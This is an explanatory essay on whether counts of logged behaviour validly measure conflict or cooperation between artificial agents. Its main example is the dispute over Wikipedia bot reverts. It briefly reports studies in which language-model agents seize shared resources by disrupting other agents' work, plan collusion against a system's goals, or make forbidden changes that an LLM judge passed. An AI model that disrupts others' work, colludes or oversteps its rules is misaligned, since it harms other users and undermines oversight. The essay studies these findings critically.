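# When counts of behaviour show conflict or cooperation between artificial agents

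## What a count must show before it measures conflict or cooperation

An artificial agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them with some independence. Examples include a bot that edits an encyclopedia, a program that sets prices, and a language model (a program trained to produce text) that can also run commands on a computer. Many such agents now work in the same places, and researchers want to know whether they fight or cooperate. Because neither is easy to observe, researchers tend to count something that is easy to record, such as edits undone, resources taken, defections in a game or prices raised, and treat the total as a measure of conflict or cooperation.

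*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for agents that share a computer, describes a case in which agent A has just finished downloading a large dataset. Agent B has to install a package on the same machine and finds the disk full. B clears the Downloads folder and installs the package, and A must start its download again. B may have known that A would lose the file, or it may have taken the file for clutter, with no information that anyone needed it. The machine's log would show one program undoing another's work in either case, so a researcher who counts a thousand such deletions needs more evidence before treating the total as a measure of conflict.

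### Constructs, proxies and validity

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute, such as latent hostility, that a researcher postulates and assumes to be reflected in test performance. For artificial agents, the constructs here are conflict and cooperativeness. A proxy is an observable quantity, such as the number of deletions, that a researcher uses in place of the construct. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the proxy as a measure of the construct.

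Cronbach and Meehl give a hypothetical example in which scores on a test X correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. As a prediction of sweating, this needs no defence. But if someone claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, another explanation is that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would sweat too. Cronbach and Meehl then supply more results. X correlates at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, at 0.45 with acquaintances' ratings of tenseness, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. The near-zero correlation with vocational aims rules out ambition, because a measure of ambition should correlate with them.

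Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, extended the idea beyond tests. Messick used "score" to mean any coding of regularities in observed behaviour, including the behaviour of groups, and held that validity belongs to the interpretation of the score, not to the instrument. A count of deletions could therefore be an excellent measure of lost work but a poor measure of hostility. According to Messick, a measure can fail by being too narrow or too broad. A count of deletions is too narrow a measure of conflict because it misses agents that deprive others of processor time, and it is too broad if it includes routine clean-up. Messick had also argued, in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), that validity is a matter of degree, so the useful question about a proxy is how strongly the evidence supports the interpretation placed on it.

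Three kinds of evidence recur. Convergent evidence is agreement between independent measures of the same construct. Discriminant evidence is the lack of a strong link between the measure and things it should differ from. Criterion evidence is a link between the measure and an outside result that people care about, such as later performance on a real task.

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out the first two as a pair and shows that a test can fail by correlating too highly with tests of other traits. Its example is a test of social intelligence whose parts correlated with one another at 0.23 to 0.31, and with the parts of a test of general mental alertness at 0.29 to 0.48. There was therefore little reason to think the social intelligence test measured something separate from mental alertness.

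Measures of cooperation carry the same risk, because an agent may score badly through incompetence. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) compared eight language models by putting groups of ten identical agents through a task in which helping carried no penalty. General capability and performance on the task correlated at only 0.16. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. This is discriminant evidence, but it is thin, because with eight models a correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) provides criterion evidence. It measured 41 models in six games from behavioural economics and found that their behaviour in the games predicted how well teams of them later did on scientific work.

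A measure can be consistent without being valid, and consistency is much easier to achieve. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had a language model judge 2,160 customer-service episodes that other models had handled. When asked twice about the same episode, the judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database, on 56.2% of episodes. In 11 episodes the agent had made a change that the rules forbade, and the judge passed at least 10 of them. A script that counts deletions will be even more consistent, since it returns the same total every time, but that doesn't show what the total means.

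Researchers often use a measure without showing that it measures what they say it does. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. More than half of the benchmarks had a contested definition of what they were meant to measure, or no definition, and slightly under half came with no argument or evidence for their validity.

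### What "conflict" can mean

Definition is the harder half of the problem here, because "conflict" has several ordinary meanings that come apart once the parties are programs.

Conflict can mean opposed aims, where success for one agent means failure for the other, as in chess. A and B don't have opposed aims, since a bigger disk would satisfy both, but they do compete for space. Xie and colleagues point out that even sharing a resource is not yet a conflict. To establish that the agents have something to fight over before counting any fighting, they include a case in their benchmark only if B's task succeeds when the resource is free, runs into trouble while A holds it, and succeeds again once A releases it.

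Agents with identical aims can still obstruct each other if their instructions conflict. The 2025 survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports an experiment with two driving models that both had to clear the way for an ambulance. Researchers trained one on American rules, under which drivers pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. A count of blocked ambulances would make the models look hostile to each other, but the survey classifies such failures as "miscoordination" and reserves "conflict" for agents whose goals differ.

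Conflict can mean behaviour that harms another agent or its work, which is the meaning logs capture best. But the harm may be accidental. In *Organizational Conflict*, a study of human organisations, Pondy (1967) distinguished conflict by whether the person knows about the harm. Someone who unknowingly blocks a colleague's goal is not engaged in conflict, but someone who acknowledges the colleague's complaint and carries on is. To test software for this, one could put a notice in the Downloads folder and see whether B still empties it. The test works only for agents that can take the notice into account. A fixed script would carry on regardless, so its persistence would not be evidence of conflict.

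Finally, conflict can mean disagreement between the people who run the agents. Two owners may be at odds although their programs never meet, or get along while their programs undo each other's work because nobody has compared the settings. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes how even agents that one organisation controls can each pursue a sensible objective and leave the organisation worse off. When bots on Wikipedia undo one another's edits, any or none of these meanings could apply.

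Some authors define conflict by its results. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says that, when agents' goals partly differ, an outcome is a conflict if some other outcome would have left at least one agent better off and none worse off. This definition covers wars, but it also lets a researcher find conflict where there were no hostile acts, such as in a lake that was overfished without any boat interfering with another. A footnote in the survey notes that most people use the word more narrowly.

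### What "cooperation" can mean

"Cooperation" is just as ambiguous. West, Griffin and Gardner complained in *Social semantics* that biologists slow their own field by using one term for different things and different terms for the same thing. *Taxonomy of Cooperation and Reciprocity* lists ten types, from trade to philanthropy, and many of them are barely related. Four meanings matter most for artificial agents.

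Agents may share an aim, like teammates who win or lose together. The ambulance drivers shared an aim, but it did not help them. Agents may also coordinate their actions, which rivals do too. For example, two drivers racing to the same parking space still keep to the same side of the road. Or an agent may forgo a gain to benefit others. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* reserves "altruism" for this willingness to give up payoffs and uses "cooperation" for behaviour that benefits someone else. A count of helpful acts cannot distinguish altruism from cooperation unless helping lowers the helper's own payoff.

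*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines collusion as a subset of agents coordinating to steer a system away from its joint objective. Sellers who all keep their prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense, so a high cooperation score may be good or bad depending on who is outside the group. The paper also found a failure of convergent evidence. Some agents planned in their messages to collude but then often chose actions that were not collusive, which the paper calls "collusion on paper". Counting messages and counting actions would give different results for the same agents, so researchers have to decide whether they are measuring plans to collude or collusive actions.

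### The prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on cooperation starts from one small game. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
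|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names. R, the reward for mutual cooperation, is 3. S, the sucker's payoff for cooperating with a defector, is 0. T, the temptation to defect against a cooperator, is 4. P, the punishment for mutual defection, is 1. A player always scores one point more by defecting: 4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But if both defect for this reason, each gets 1 when they could have had 3. This is a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent has a reason to defect although all do better if all cooperate.

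A player in the prisoner's dilemma has two reasons to defect, and a count of defections doesn't distinguish them. T exceeds R, so a player may defect to exploit a cooperator, which Leibo and colleagues call greed. P exceeds S, so a player may also defect to avoid being exploited, which they call fear. The payoffs in Chicken leave only greed as a reason to defect, and those in Stag Hunt leave only fear. Running the same agent in all three games would show more about it than running it in a long series of prisoner's dilemmas.

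Leibo and colleagues insist that cooperativeness is a property of policies, the rules by which agents choose moves from what they observe, rather than of single moves. Counting defections against only one partner can make very different policies look alike. Tit-for-tat, for example, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Over 100 rounds against a partner that always defects, it defects 99 times, while a policy of unconditional defection defects 100 times. But two tit-for-tat players never defect against each other, so a researcher has to change the partner to tell the policies apart. In games where no move is labelled "defect", the researcher must also choose a behaviour to stand for defection, as Leibo and colleagues did with firing a beam in a game about gathering apples.

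### Why rare conflict makes a count misleading

Even with a good definition of conflict and a good marker for it, a count can mislead if conflict is rare. In an invented example, one agent changes another's work 10,000 times, and 100 of those changes (1%) are real conflicts. The marker flags 90 of the 100 conflicts (90%) and 495 of the 9,900 routine changes (5%). Of the 585 flagged changes, only about 15% are conflicts.

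Even a marker that caught all 100 conflicts would raise the share of flagged events that are real conflicts to only about 17%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 48%. The share also depends on how common conflicts are. If they made up a fifth of all events, 82% of the events flagged by the original marker would be real conflicts.

Trends in the flagged total can also mislead. If routine activity doubles while the number of conflicts stays at 100, the total rises from 585 to 1,080, which would look like escalating conflict.

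In principle, the researcher can correct for this by having people examine a sample of events and estimate the marker's error rates. With the rates above, 5% of 10,000 gives 500 flags that would appear even if there were no conflict. Subtracting these from 585 and dividing the remaining 85 by 0.85 (the gap between the two rates) gives the true count of 100. But a small error in the estimated rates can change the result greatly. If the researcher puts the false-alarm rate at 4% when it is really 5%, the corrected count is about 215, more than double the true number.

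### Four questions for any count

Researchers who use a count of behaviour to measure conflict or cooperation therefore need to explain what they counted, what they took the count to show, what else would produce the same count, and which test would distinguish between the explanations.

In *ClashBench*, Xie and colleagues staged 268 clashes over resources and counted the runs in which the agent completed its own task while the other task failed a health check. This happened in 44.5% of runs, which they took to show that agents seize resources by disrupting work already under way. But the other task might fail without the agent having targeted it, and the count does not distinguish an agent that missed the clash from one that saw it and went ahead. So they also had a language model check the full record of each run for deliberate action against the resource that the other task held. It found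 such action in 57.1% of runs, a higher figure partly because it includes failed attempts. A manual check of 50 cases found the model 98% accurate, and because the behaviour was so common, a few false positives would change the figure little.

The emptied folder is still somewhat ambiguous. The reader recorded deliberate interference in 36.1% of the runs in which the agent never explicitly recognised a conflict. An agent can delete a file on purpose without realising that it is somebody else's work.

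## Wikipedia bots: how reverts came to be read as fights

Bots were reverting one another's edits on Wikipedia long before language models shared a disk, and the site's public edit history makes these reverts easy to count. In *Even good bots fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) counted about ten years of them and described them as disagreement and conflict. The study drew wide press coverage, but Geiger and Halfaker (2017) later concluded in *Operationalizing conflict and cooperation between automated software agents in Wikipedia* that most of the supposed fights were routine work.

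An editing bot is a script that changes articles automatically. Bots check spelling, undo vandalism, import content and maintain links, among other tasks. Each has a human owner, who runs it from a separate account and must get it approved under the site's bot policy. Bots usually make up less than 0.1% of a language edition's editors, but in 2014 they made about 15% of all Wikipedia edits.

A revert is an edit that undoes an earlier one by restoring a previous version of the page. Researchers usually find reverts by hashing, which *A practical approach to language complexity* (2012) describes. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and two different texts almost never share one. A program computes the hash of every version of an article and looks for repeats. If version 7 has the same hash as version 5, whoever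 saved version 7 has undone version 6.

The method works in any language and doesn't require anyone to read the articles, so researchers can apply it to a whole encyclopedia. It misses partial reverts, in which an editor removes only some of a change, and it doesn't show why an editor restored the old version. If several edits lie between the two matching versions, Tsvetkova and colleagues count only the editor who made the first one as reverted.

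### Reverts as a measure of conflict between people

Researchers had already used reverts to measure conflict between human editors. In *He says, she says*, Kittur, Suh, Pendleton and colleagues (2007) compared article statistics, including the number of reverts, with the dispute tags that Wikipedia's editors had placed on the articles, and found that more reverts strongly predicted conflict. But as Geiger and Halfaker point out, Kittur and colleagues also cautioned that a single revert does not indicate conflict, because reverting is an ordinary part of how editors negotiate. Repeated reverts back and forth do suggest conflict. A widely cited essay on English Wikipedia even advises editors to make bold changes, revert those they find unacceptable and then discuss them.

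In *Edit wars in Wikipedia* (2011), Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues tested how well reverts could identify disputed articles. They started with 40 articles, half chosen for high controversy and half for low, and found no revert total that cleanly separated the two groups. The uncontroversial article on Benjamin Franklin had 1,494 reverts detectable in both the text and editors' comments, while the highly controversial "Israel and the apartheid analogy" had 659. *The most controversial topics in Wikipedia* (2013), which Yasseri co-wrote, explains that reverting is "very much part of the normal workflow", especially for repairing vandalism.

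Sumi and colleagues therefore counted only mutual reverts, in which two editors have each reverted the other on the same article. Each mutual revert adds the smaller of the two editors' edit totals for that article. A veteran with 500 edits and a vandal with 2 would add 2 to the score, while veterans with 500 and 300 edits would add 300. After leaving out the topmost pair, so that a quarrel between two people does not dominate, they multiply the sum by *E*, the number of editors involved in mutual reverts:

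*M* = *E* × Σ min(*N*ᵈ, *N*ʳ)

Here *N*ᵈ and *N*ʳ are the total numbers of edits made by the reverted editor and the reverting editor. The researchers checked the measure, *M*, by reading random samples of 30 pages. At an *M* of about 50, 27% of the pages were controversial, and at about 5,600, 97% were. They also compared rankings by reverts, mutual reverts and *M*, using the top 30 pages in each of five language editions. On average, 85% of the top pages by reverts were controversial, compared with 92% by mutual reverts and 95% by *M*. Judged by *M*, fewer than 1% of English articles were seriously disputed.

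This is good evidence for treating mutual reverts between experienced editors as disputes, but it doesn't automatically apply to bots. Weighting by edit totals works because vandals have few edits. Approved bots are not vandals, so the weighting would not remove any routine reverting they do. Tsvetkova and colleagues did not use this weighting, and their totals include every revert of one bot by another. They cite the research on humans to support the claim that systematic reverts indicate conflict, and do not report having people judge a sample of bot-bot reverts.

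### The bot counts

Their data cover 13 language editions from Wikipedia's launch in January 2001 to 2010 (for some editions, into 2011). They found 6,627 possible bots by collecting accounts with some spelling of "bot" in the name and adding accounts with official bot status. After checking the accounts' user pages, many of them by hand, they kept 1,549 and linked each to its owner. They merged bots that belonged to the same person and dropped reverts between a bot and its owner. They also set aside human vandals, defined as editors whose edits had all been reverted.

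On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the period, while humans reverted other humans an average of 3 times. But bots also made far more edits. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, reverts of other bots made up 0.2% of bots' edits, and reverts of other humans made up 7.9% of humans' edits. Combined with the averages, these percentages imply roughly 50,000 edits per bot and 40 per human. Per edit, humans reverted each other about 40 times as often as bots did. Tsvetkova and colleagues write that the higher total for bots "does not mean that bots fight more than humans".

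The same correction shrinks the difference between languages. Bots on Portuguese Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 185 times, and those on German Wikipedia 24 times, a ratio of nearly eight to one. As a share of edits, the figures are 0.6% and 0.4%.

Mutual reverts were also more common between bots. On English Wikipedia, 46% of bot pairs with any reverts between them had reverts in both directions, compared with 9% of human pairs. This looks more like the warning sign that Kittur and colleagues described. However, two bots that each make tens of thousands of edits have many more chances to revert each other than two people with 40 edits each, so activity alone could explain some of the difference.

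The gap between successive reverts also differed. It was typically about a month for bots, while for humans it clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that bots are slower because they work through articles systematically, whereas people use tools that alert them to new edits. They also mention a rule that usually makes bots wait ten seconds between edits, but this can explain little of a month-long gap.

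The number of bot-bot reverts kept rising over the decade, even as growth in the number of bots slowed. The share of pairs with mutual reverts stayed about level or rose slightly. Tsvetkova and colleagues took this as a sign that owners had not become faster at spotting conflicts between their bots. This assumes that the reverts were conflicts. If they were maintenance, the total could have risen because there was more to maintain.

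### Latency, imbalance and reciprocity

Tsvetkova and colleagues plotted the reverts between each pair of editors over time as a line that goes up one step when the first editor reverts the second and down one step when the second reverts the first. They described each line with three measures.

Latency is the average base-10 logarithm of the seconds between successive reverts. Reverts spaced a day apart give a latency of about 4.9, and reverts spaced a month apart give about 6.4. The logarithm keeps one very long gap from outweighing many short ones.

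Imbalance is the share of reverts between two editors that the other editor did not return. If *r*ᵢ is the number of times editor *i* reverted editor *j*, and *r*ⱼ is the number of times *j* reverted *i*, the imbalance is |*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| / (*r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ).

A turning point occurs when one editor makes a revert and the other makes the next one. Reciprocity is the number of turning points divided by the largest number possible, *r*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ − 1.

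With four reverts between bots A and B, there can be at most three turning points:

| Who reverts, in order | Height of the line | Imbalance | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0/4 = 0 | 3/3 = 1 |
| A, A, A, A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4/4 = 1 | 0/3 = 0 |
| A, A, B, B | 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0/4 = 0 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |

Strict alternation gives the lowest imbalance and the highest reciprocity, and one-sided reverting gives the opposite. Both measures are needed because two bots can revert each other equally often without taking turns, as in the last row.

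None of the three measures depends on where the reverts happened. The sequence A, B, A, B could be two bots changing one sentence back and forth or four unrelated edits on four articles. Both would score 0 for imbalance and 1 for reciprocity, although only the first resembles an edit war. Sumi and colleagues had avoided this by requiring mutual reverts to be on the same article.

Tsvetkova and colleagues then used k-means clustering, which puts cases with similar values together, to sort all pairs with more than five reverts into four groups: fast unbalanced, slow unbalanced, somewhat balanced and well balanced. On English Wikipedia, 20% of bot pairs were fast and unbalanced, compared with 43% of human pairs. The two balanced groups held 52% of bot pairs and 42% of human pairs, a fairly modest difference. On Czech Wikipedia, the balanced groups held 77% of bot pairs and 30% of human pairs.

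K-means will divide any data into whatever number of groups the user chooses, so the researchers tested whether the groups were well separated. One test favoured four groups. The silhouette method, which compares how close each case is to its own group with how close it is to the nearest other group, indicated that the data did not cluster well. The researchers say they do not claim the groups are natural and use them only to compare bots with humans. The four types are therefore a convenient way to divide a continuum and do not show that bots have four distinct styles of fighting.

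### Uncoordinated owners and links between languages

Tsvetkova and colleagues traced most of the reverts to bots that maintained links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Japan to the French article "Japon". At the time, these links were part of each page's underlying text, so editing one changed the page's hash, just as rewriting a paragraph would.

One explanation for the reverts is that individual editors created and ran bots without a formal way to coordinate with other owners, and that language editions had slightly different naming conventions. Two bots following different conventions could keep correcting each other's links for years without either owner noticing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* would class this as miscoordination because both bots have the same goal.

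A few bots, including Xqbot, EmausBot, SieBot and VolkovBot, were among those that reverted other bots most, and all of them specialised in links between languages. The articles with the most bot-bot reverts also tended to be the same across language editions, among them those on Uzbekistan, Niels Bohr and Arnold Schwarzenegger, whereas the articles that people fought over most tended to concern local figures and differed between languages. These patterns are fairly strong evidence that work on links between languages produced the reverts, but much weaker evidence that the bots disagreed, since bots replacing outdated links would leave the same patterns.

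In early 2013, many language editions began to take their links from Wikidata, a shared database, so bots no longer had to maintain them separately on each page. Since link bots had largely driven the results, Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the conflict they had observed "no longer occurs today". They added that reverts between bots were a small part of what bots did, and that Wikipedia, which approves and monitors its bots, might not represent the rest of the internet.

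### From "disagreement" to "bot wars"

The paper's language was stronger than these qualifications. Its abstract puts "fights" in quotation marks, but the main text describes bots on Portuguese Wikipedia as those that "fight the most", though the same passage explains the figure by how much they edit. According to the discussion section, bots interact as unpredictably and inefficiently as humans do.

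*Our knowledge of how automated agents interact is rather poor* (Yasseri, Floridi and Sutcliffe, 2017), an interview from that June, quotes two of the study's co-authors going further. Yasseri said he found the bots' "rather antagonistic interactions" surprising because they followed the same rules and had the same goal. The philosopher Luciano Floridi called it "far from reassuring" that bots "can be as bad as humans". Neither mentioned that bots reverted a smaller share of the time than humans did, or that they and their co-authors thought the conflict was over.

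The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Computer bots are more like humans than you might think* (2017), had "fights lasting years" in its headline. It mentioned that such conflicts were a small proportion of bots' activity but left out the change in 2013. It also described the English figure of 105 reverts as "three times the rate of human reverts". The paper's averages are 105 for bots and 3 for humans, a ratio of about 35, and the bots' figure is lower than the humans' when measured per edit. The release attributed the German figure of 24, compared with the Portuguese 185, to "relative efficiency" without correcting for editing volume. The Hindu, an Indian newspaper, repeated that comparison.

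The language of war appeared before the paper was formally published. *The bots of (edit) war* (2016), a September post on the discussion site MetaFilter, opened with the averages of 3 and 105. After publication, SiliconANGLE's *Rogue intelligent agents?* (2017) described persistent wars in which bots changed each other's edits back and forth. Popular Science's *Wikipedia bots spent years fighting silent, tiny battles with each other* warned readers against treating the bots as people with vendettas, although its headline called the reverts battles.

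Wikimedia UK, a charity that supports Wikipedia, replied by listing the useful jobs that bots do and said that journalists often failed to capture the site's complexity. It did not dispute that there had been conflict, and accepted that bots' rules had sometimes clashed.

ScienceAlert, a science news site, wrote of a "cold cyber war" in which bots kept reverting each other to have the last word. Its main example was Xqbot and Darknessbot, which had clashed on over 3,600 articles. Xqbot had reverted Darknessbot more than 2,000 times, and Darknessbot had reverted Xqbot about 1,700 times. That is roughly 3,700 reverts, or about one per article. On these rounded figures, only about 100 of the articles could have had a second revert, so on nearly all of them neither bot had reverted the other back.

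## Wikipedia bots: what the reverts turned out to be

Geiger and Halfaker looked up what Xqbot and DarknessBot had been editing and found two bots doing the same job with the same code. Both bots repaired redirects, which are pages that only send the reader to another page. "Obama", for example, leads to the article "Barack Obama". If someone renames an article, a redirect to its old title leads to a second redirect, and only then to the article. Wikipedians call these double redirects, and many bots correct them.

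One page that both bots edited was "Japan-United States relations", spelled with a hyphen. It became a redirect when someone renamed the article, and two more renamings followed:

| Date | What people did | Where the redirect then pointed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Replaced the hyphen in the article's title with a dash | The title with an unspaced dash |
| February 2009 | Put spaces around the dash | The title with a spaced dash, after Xqbot updated it |
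| September 2009 | Took the spaces out again | The title with an unspaced dash, after DarknessBot updated it |

DarknessBot's edit left the page with exactly the text it had before Xqbot's edit, so any program that detects reverts by comparing hashes will count it as a revert of Xqbot. Another 24 redirects to the article needed the same repair, and each produced a revert within minutes.

If Xqbot had reached the page first in September, it would have made the same edit and reverted itself. Tsvetkova and colleagues excluded bots' self-reverts, so the supposed attack would not have appeared in their data, even though the page would have changed in the same way. Only the editors who renamed the article could have been in conflict, and Geiger and Halfaker doubt that they were, since months passed between the renamings and Wikipedia's style guide can change in that time.

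Slashdot's *Study Reveals Bot-On-Bot Editing Wars Raging On Wikipedia's Pages* lists Alexander of Greece, a district in Taiwan and Aston Villa football club among the subjects the two bots clashed over. Bots that follow renamings would visit such a mixture of pages, while a dispute about content seems unlikely to cover all three.

### How the re-analysis sorted the reverts

Geiger and Halfaker disputed the first study's interpretation of reverts as conflict, but not its method of finding them. They used the same hashing method on seven language editions (English, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Chinese) from January 2001 to December 2016. They identified bots from Wikipedia's records of accounts that have or once had bot status, and from lists of bots that editors maintain by hand. This gave 6,522 accounts, including some without "bot" in their names, such as ArticleGrinder.

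They found 924,945 bot-bot reverts, of which 561,936 were in articles. The rest were in places such as discussion pages and administrators' work queues. Bot-bot reverts made up 0.5% to 1% of bots' edits to articles in each language.

Geiger and Halfaker then calculated two measures for each revert. One was time to revert, the delay between an edit and the edit that undid it. (The first study's latency was the time between reverts.) If one bot undoes another's edit after five minutes, the two may well be at odds, but after five years it is more likely that the rules or the facts have changed. The median delay for articles was 62 days, ranging from 13 days in Japanese to 138 days in English. The English median rose from 26 days in 2008 to 299 days in 2016.

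A long delay between reverts is weak evidence by itself that two bots aren't in conflict, because a bot that visits each page every two months can't respond sooner, even if its instructions directly oppose the other bot's.

The other measure was how many times the same two bots had reverted each other on the same page. In 528,104 cases, or 93.9% of article reverts, the pair had only one revert on the page, so the reverted bot never reverted the other bot there. Another 4.5% of reverts came from pairs with two reverts on a page, and 1.5% from pairs with more than two. This is much better evidence against the popular picture of two bots endlessly reverting each other on one article.

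However, counting by pairs can miss a dispute among several bots. Suppose that bots A and C follow one rule, and B and D follow another. A adds a link, B removes it, C puts it back and D removes it again. There have been three reverts, but each was between a different pair of bots. This could happen because many Wikipedia bots share code, but Geiger and Halfaker give no figures on how often it did.

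The two measures suggested that most reverts weren't fights but didn't show what those reverts were instead. So Geiger and Halfaker read individual cases closely. They picked some at random from the extremes and middle of each measure, and added others they knew from their own experience. For each, they looked at what the edits had changed, what the developer had said the bot would do, what other editors had said about it, and which rules applied at the time. They call this method trace ethnography because it involves interpreting a site's records with knowledge gained from taking part in its community. They checked each other's interpretations and sometimes asked other Wikipedians.

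To extend their analysis from individual cases to half a million reverts, Geiger and Halfaker used edit summaries, the short notes that accompany edits. English Wikipedia requires bots to leave informative ones. They wrote over 60 patterns that matched the wording typical of particular jobs, such as fixing a double redirect. They checked a random sample of the edits each pattern matched and corrected the pattern if it matched the wrong ones. Then they looked for another kind of job among the remaining reverts and wrote a pattern for it, repeating this until few reverts were left.

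As a further check, Geiger and Halfaker generated before-and-after comparisons for 1% of the reverts in each large category and 100 in each smaller one, separately for each language. The comparisons revealed more fights and some mistakes. An early pattern treated any link to a language edition as a sign of interlanguage work, but some bots included links to their own edition while doing something else. They published the samples but no error rates, so the paper doesn't show how many reverts remained in the wrong category.

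Redirect repairs and interlanguage links accounted for 95.8% of the article reverts. The mix varied by language. In English, 45% were redirect repairs and 49% involved interlanguage links, compared with about 1% and 94% in Japanese.

### Maintenance that leaves reverts behind

Geiger and Halfaker begin their paper with a mock-serious account of a robot rampage. Between 5 and 25 March 2013, a bot called Addbot reverted 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia, deleting links that those bots had maintained for years.

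The move to Wikidata had made the links redundant, and someone had to remove the old copies from the pages. Adam Shoreland, who ran Addbot, applied on 14 February to the Bot Approvals Group, the volunteers who decide which bots may edit English Wikipedia. Shoreland explained that Addbot would check that Wikidata covered an article and then remove only the links that Wikidata listed. The group approved the application within two days. Shoreland also obtained approval from other language editions and kept a public page showing where and when the bot would run.

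The first study's data end before 2013, but its method would have counted Addbot's work as a huge amount of disagreement. The figure of 146,614 is hard to reconcile with Geiger and Halfaker's count of only 99,694 bot-bot reverts in English articles for all of 2013. The larger number presumably includes other kinds of page, or counts each edit separately when one revert undoes several.

Before Wikidata, when people renamed an English article, bots had to update the links to it in the other language editions. If people then changed the title back, the bots restored the old links, and each edition could record a revert. This may be why the first study found the same articles near the top of its lists in different languages.

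When an administrator locks a page against editing, one bot adds a notice, and another bot reverts that edit when the lock expires. The delays before these reverts cluster at 7 and 30 days, the two most common lengths for a lock. This timing is good evidence that the second bot was responding to the end of the lock, since a bot instructed to oppose the notice would have no reason to wait.

Bots also maintain to-do lists for administrators on pages outside the articles. On one English page, bots such as ClueBot NG report suspected vandals, and other bots remove each report once an administrator has dealt with it. Removing the last report often returns the page to its earlier text, which counts as a revert. Geiger and Halfaker found 54,946 bot-bot reverts on this page alone. All of them could count as conflict under the simple definition, although they were part of an agreed division of labour.

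### Bots that did work against each other

Some reverts reflected real conflict. To describe it, Geiger and Halfaker used a typology that Hinds and Bailey had developed for human teams working remotely. Task conflict is about what should be done, process conflict is about how to do it, and relationship conflict is about how people treat one another.

Suppose one developer's bot removes images that lack a proper copyright justification. If another developer thinks the images should stay, the two have a task conflict. If both want such images removed but disagree about the correct format for a justification, they have a process conflict. If one developer gets angry and writes a bot to undo all of the other's edits, they have a relationship conflict. A count of reverts would not distinguish between these three kinds of conflict.

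Mathbot and FrescoBot had a task conflict over how links were written. Mathbot maintained alphabetical lists of mathematical topics and wrote each linked article's name twice, once as the target and once as the visible text. FrescoBot shortened links in which the two were identical. It ran every month or two, and Mathbot restored the longer version at its next daily update. The conflict lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 and produced 41 reverts. The two developers had no real disagreement, and Mathbot's developer fixed the problem once someone raised it on a discussion page.

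The same pair of bots can produce both short and long delays. Mathbot could respond to FrescoBot within a day, but FrescoBot might take two months to respond to Mathbot.

The fastest run of reverts came from a bug. CyberBot II was built to find dead web links in references and add links to archived copies. In July 2016 it began deleting part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT, which repaired broken references, put the missing part back, and CyberBot II deleted it again. This happened 41 times in four days on the article "Foreign relations of the Central African Republic". Across 15 pages, the two bots reverted each other 396 times. CyberBot II's developer then switched it off, found the bug and fixed it.

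Throughout the episode, CyberBot II's edit summaries described its edits as rescuing sources. Its developer had written the message in advance, and the bug changed the bot's edits but not the message. Geiger and Halfaker cite the case as a warning about their own method, since edit summaries describe what a bot is meant to do, which may differ from what it is doing. They noticed this fight because it produced so many reverts on so few pages. A similar bug that affected each page only once would have been much easier to miss.

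In another case involving Mathbot, people did disagree. The bot linked to redirects and to disambiguation pages, which list the different meanings of a term. Mathematics editors found this useful, but it went against English Wikipedia's guidelines, and other bots kept "fixing" the links. The developers and dozens of other editors argued for two months and wrote 17,500 words. The argument began as a disagreement about the task, moved on to process and became personal for some of them. Eventually they agreed that Mathbot would follow the guidelines in articles and keep separate lists for the mathematics editors elsewhere.

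Some cases are harder to label. In August 2009, editors chose a longer name for the category of Super Nintendo games. An administrator instructed Cydebot to move the pages but forgot to update the old redirect that RussBot followed. Cydebot moved the pages, RussBot moved them back, and Cydebot moved them again. Geiger and Halfaker first discuss this case among reverts that are not conflicts between bots, but later list it as a fight and call it a process conflict. The boundary between conflicts and other reverts is therefore not sharp enough to support very precise percentages.

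These cases led Geiger and Halfaker to argue that researchers should study a bot and its developer as one unit. Developers apply for permission to run their bots, defend them in discussions and fix them when they go wrong. Many name their bots after themselves, as Cyde did with Cydebot and Xqt with Xqbot.

English Wikipedia has had a bot approvals group in some form since 2004, although the first study's explanation was that owners had no formal way to coordinate. Any editor can also complain to a bot's developer, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions. In every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedians had already noticed and resolved the problem. But they took more than two years with Mathbot and FrescoBot, so the first study was right that bots can undo each other's work for a long time before anyone steps in.

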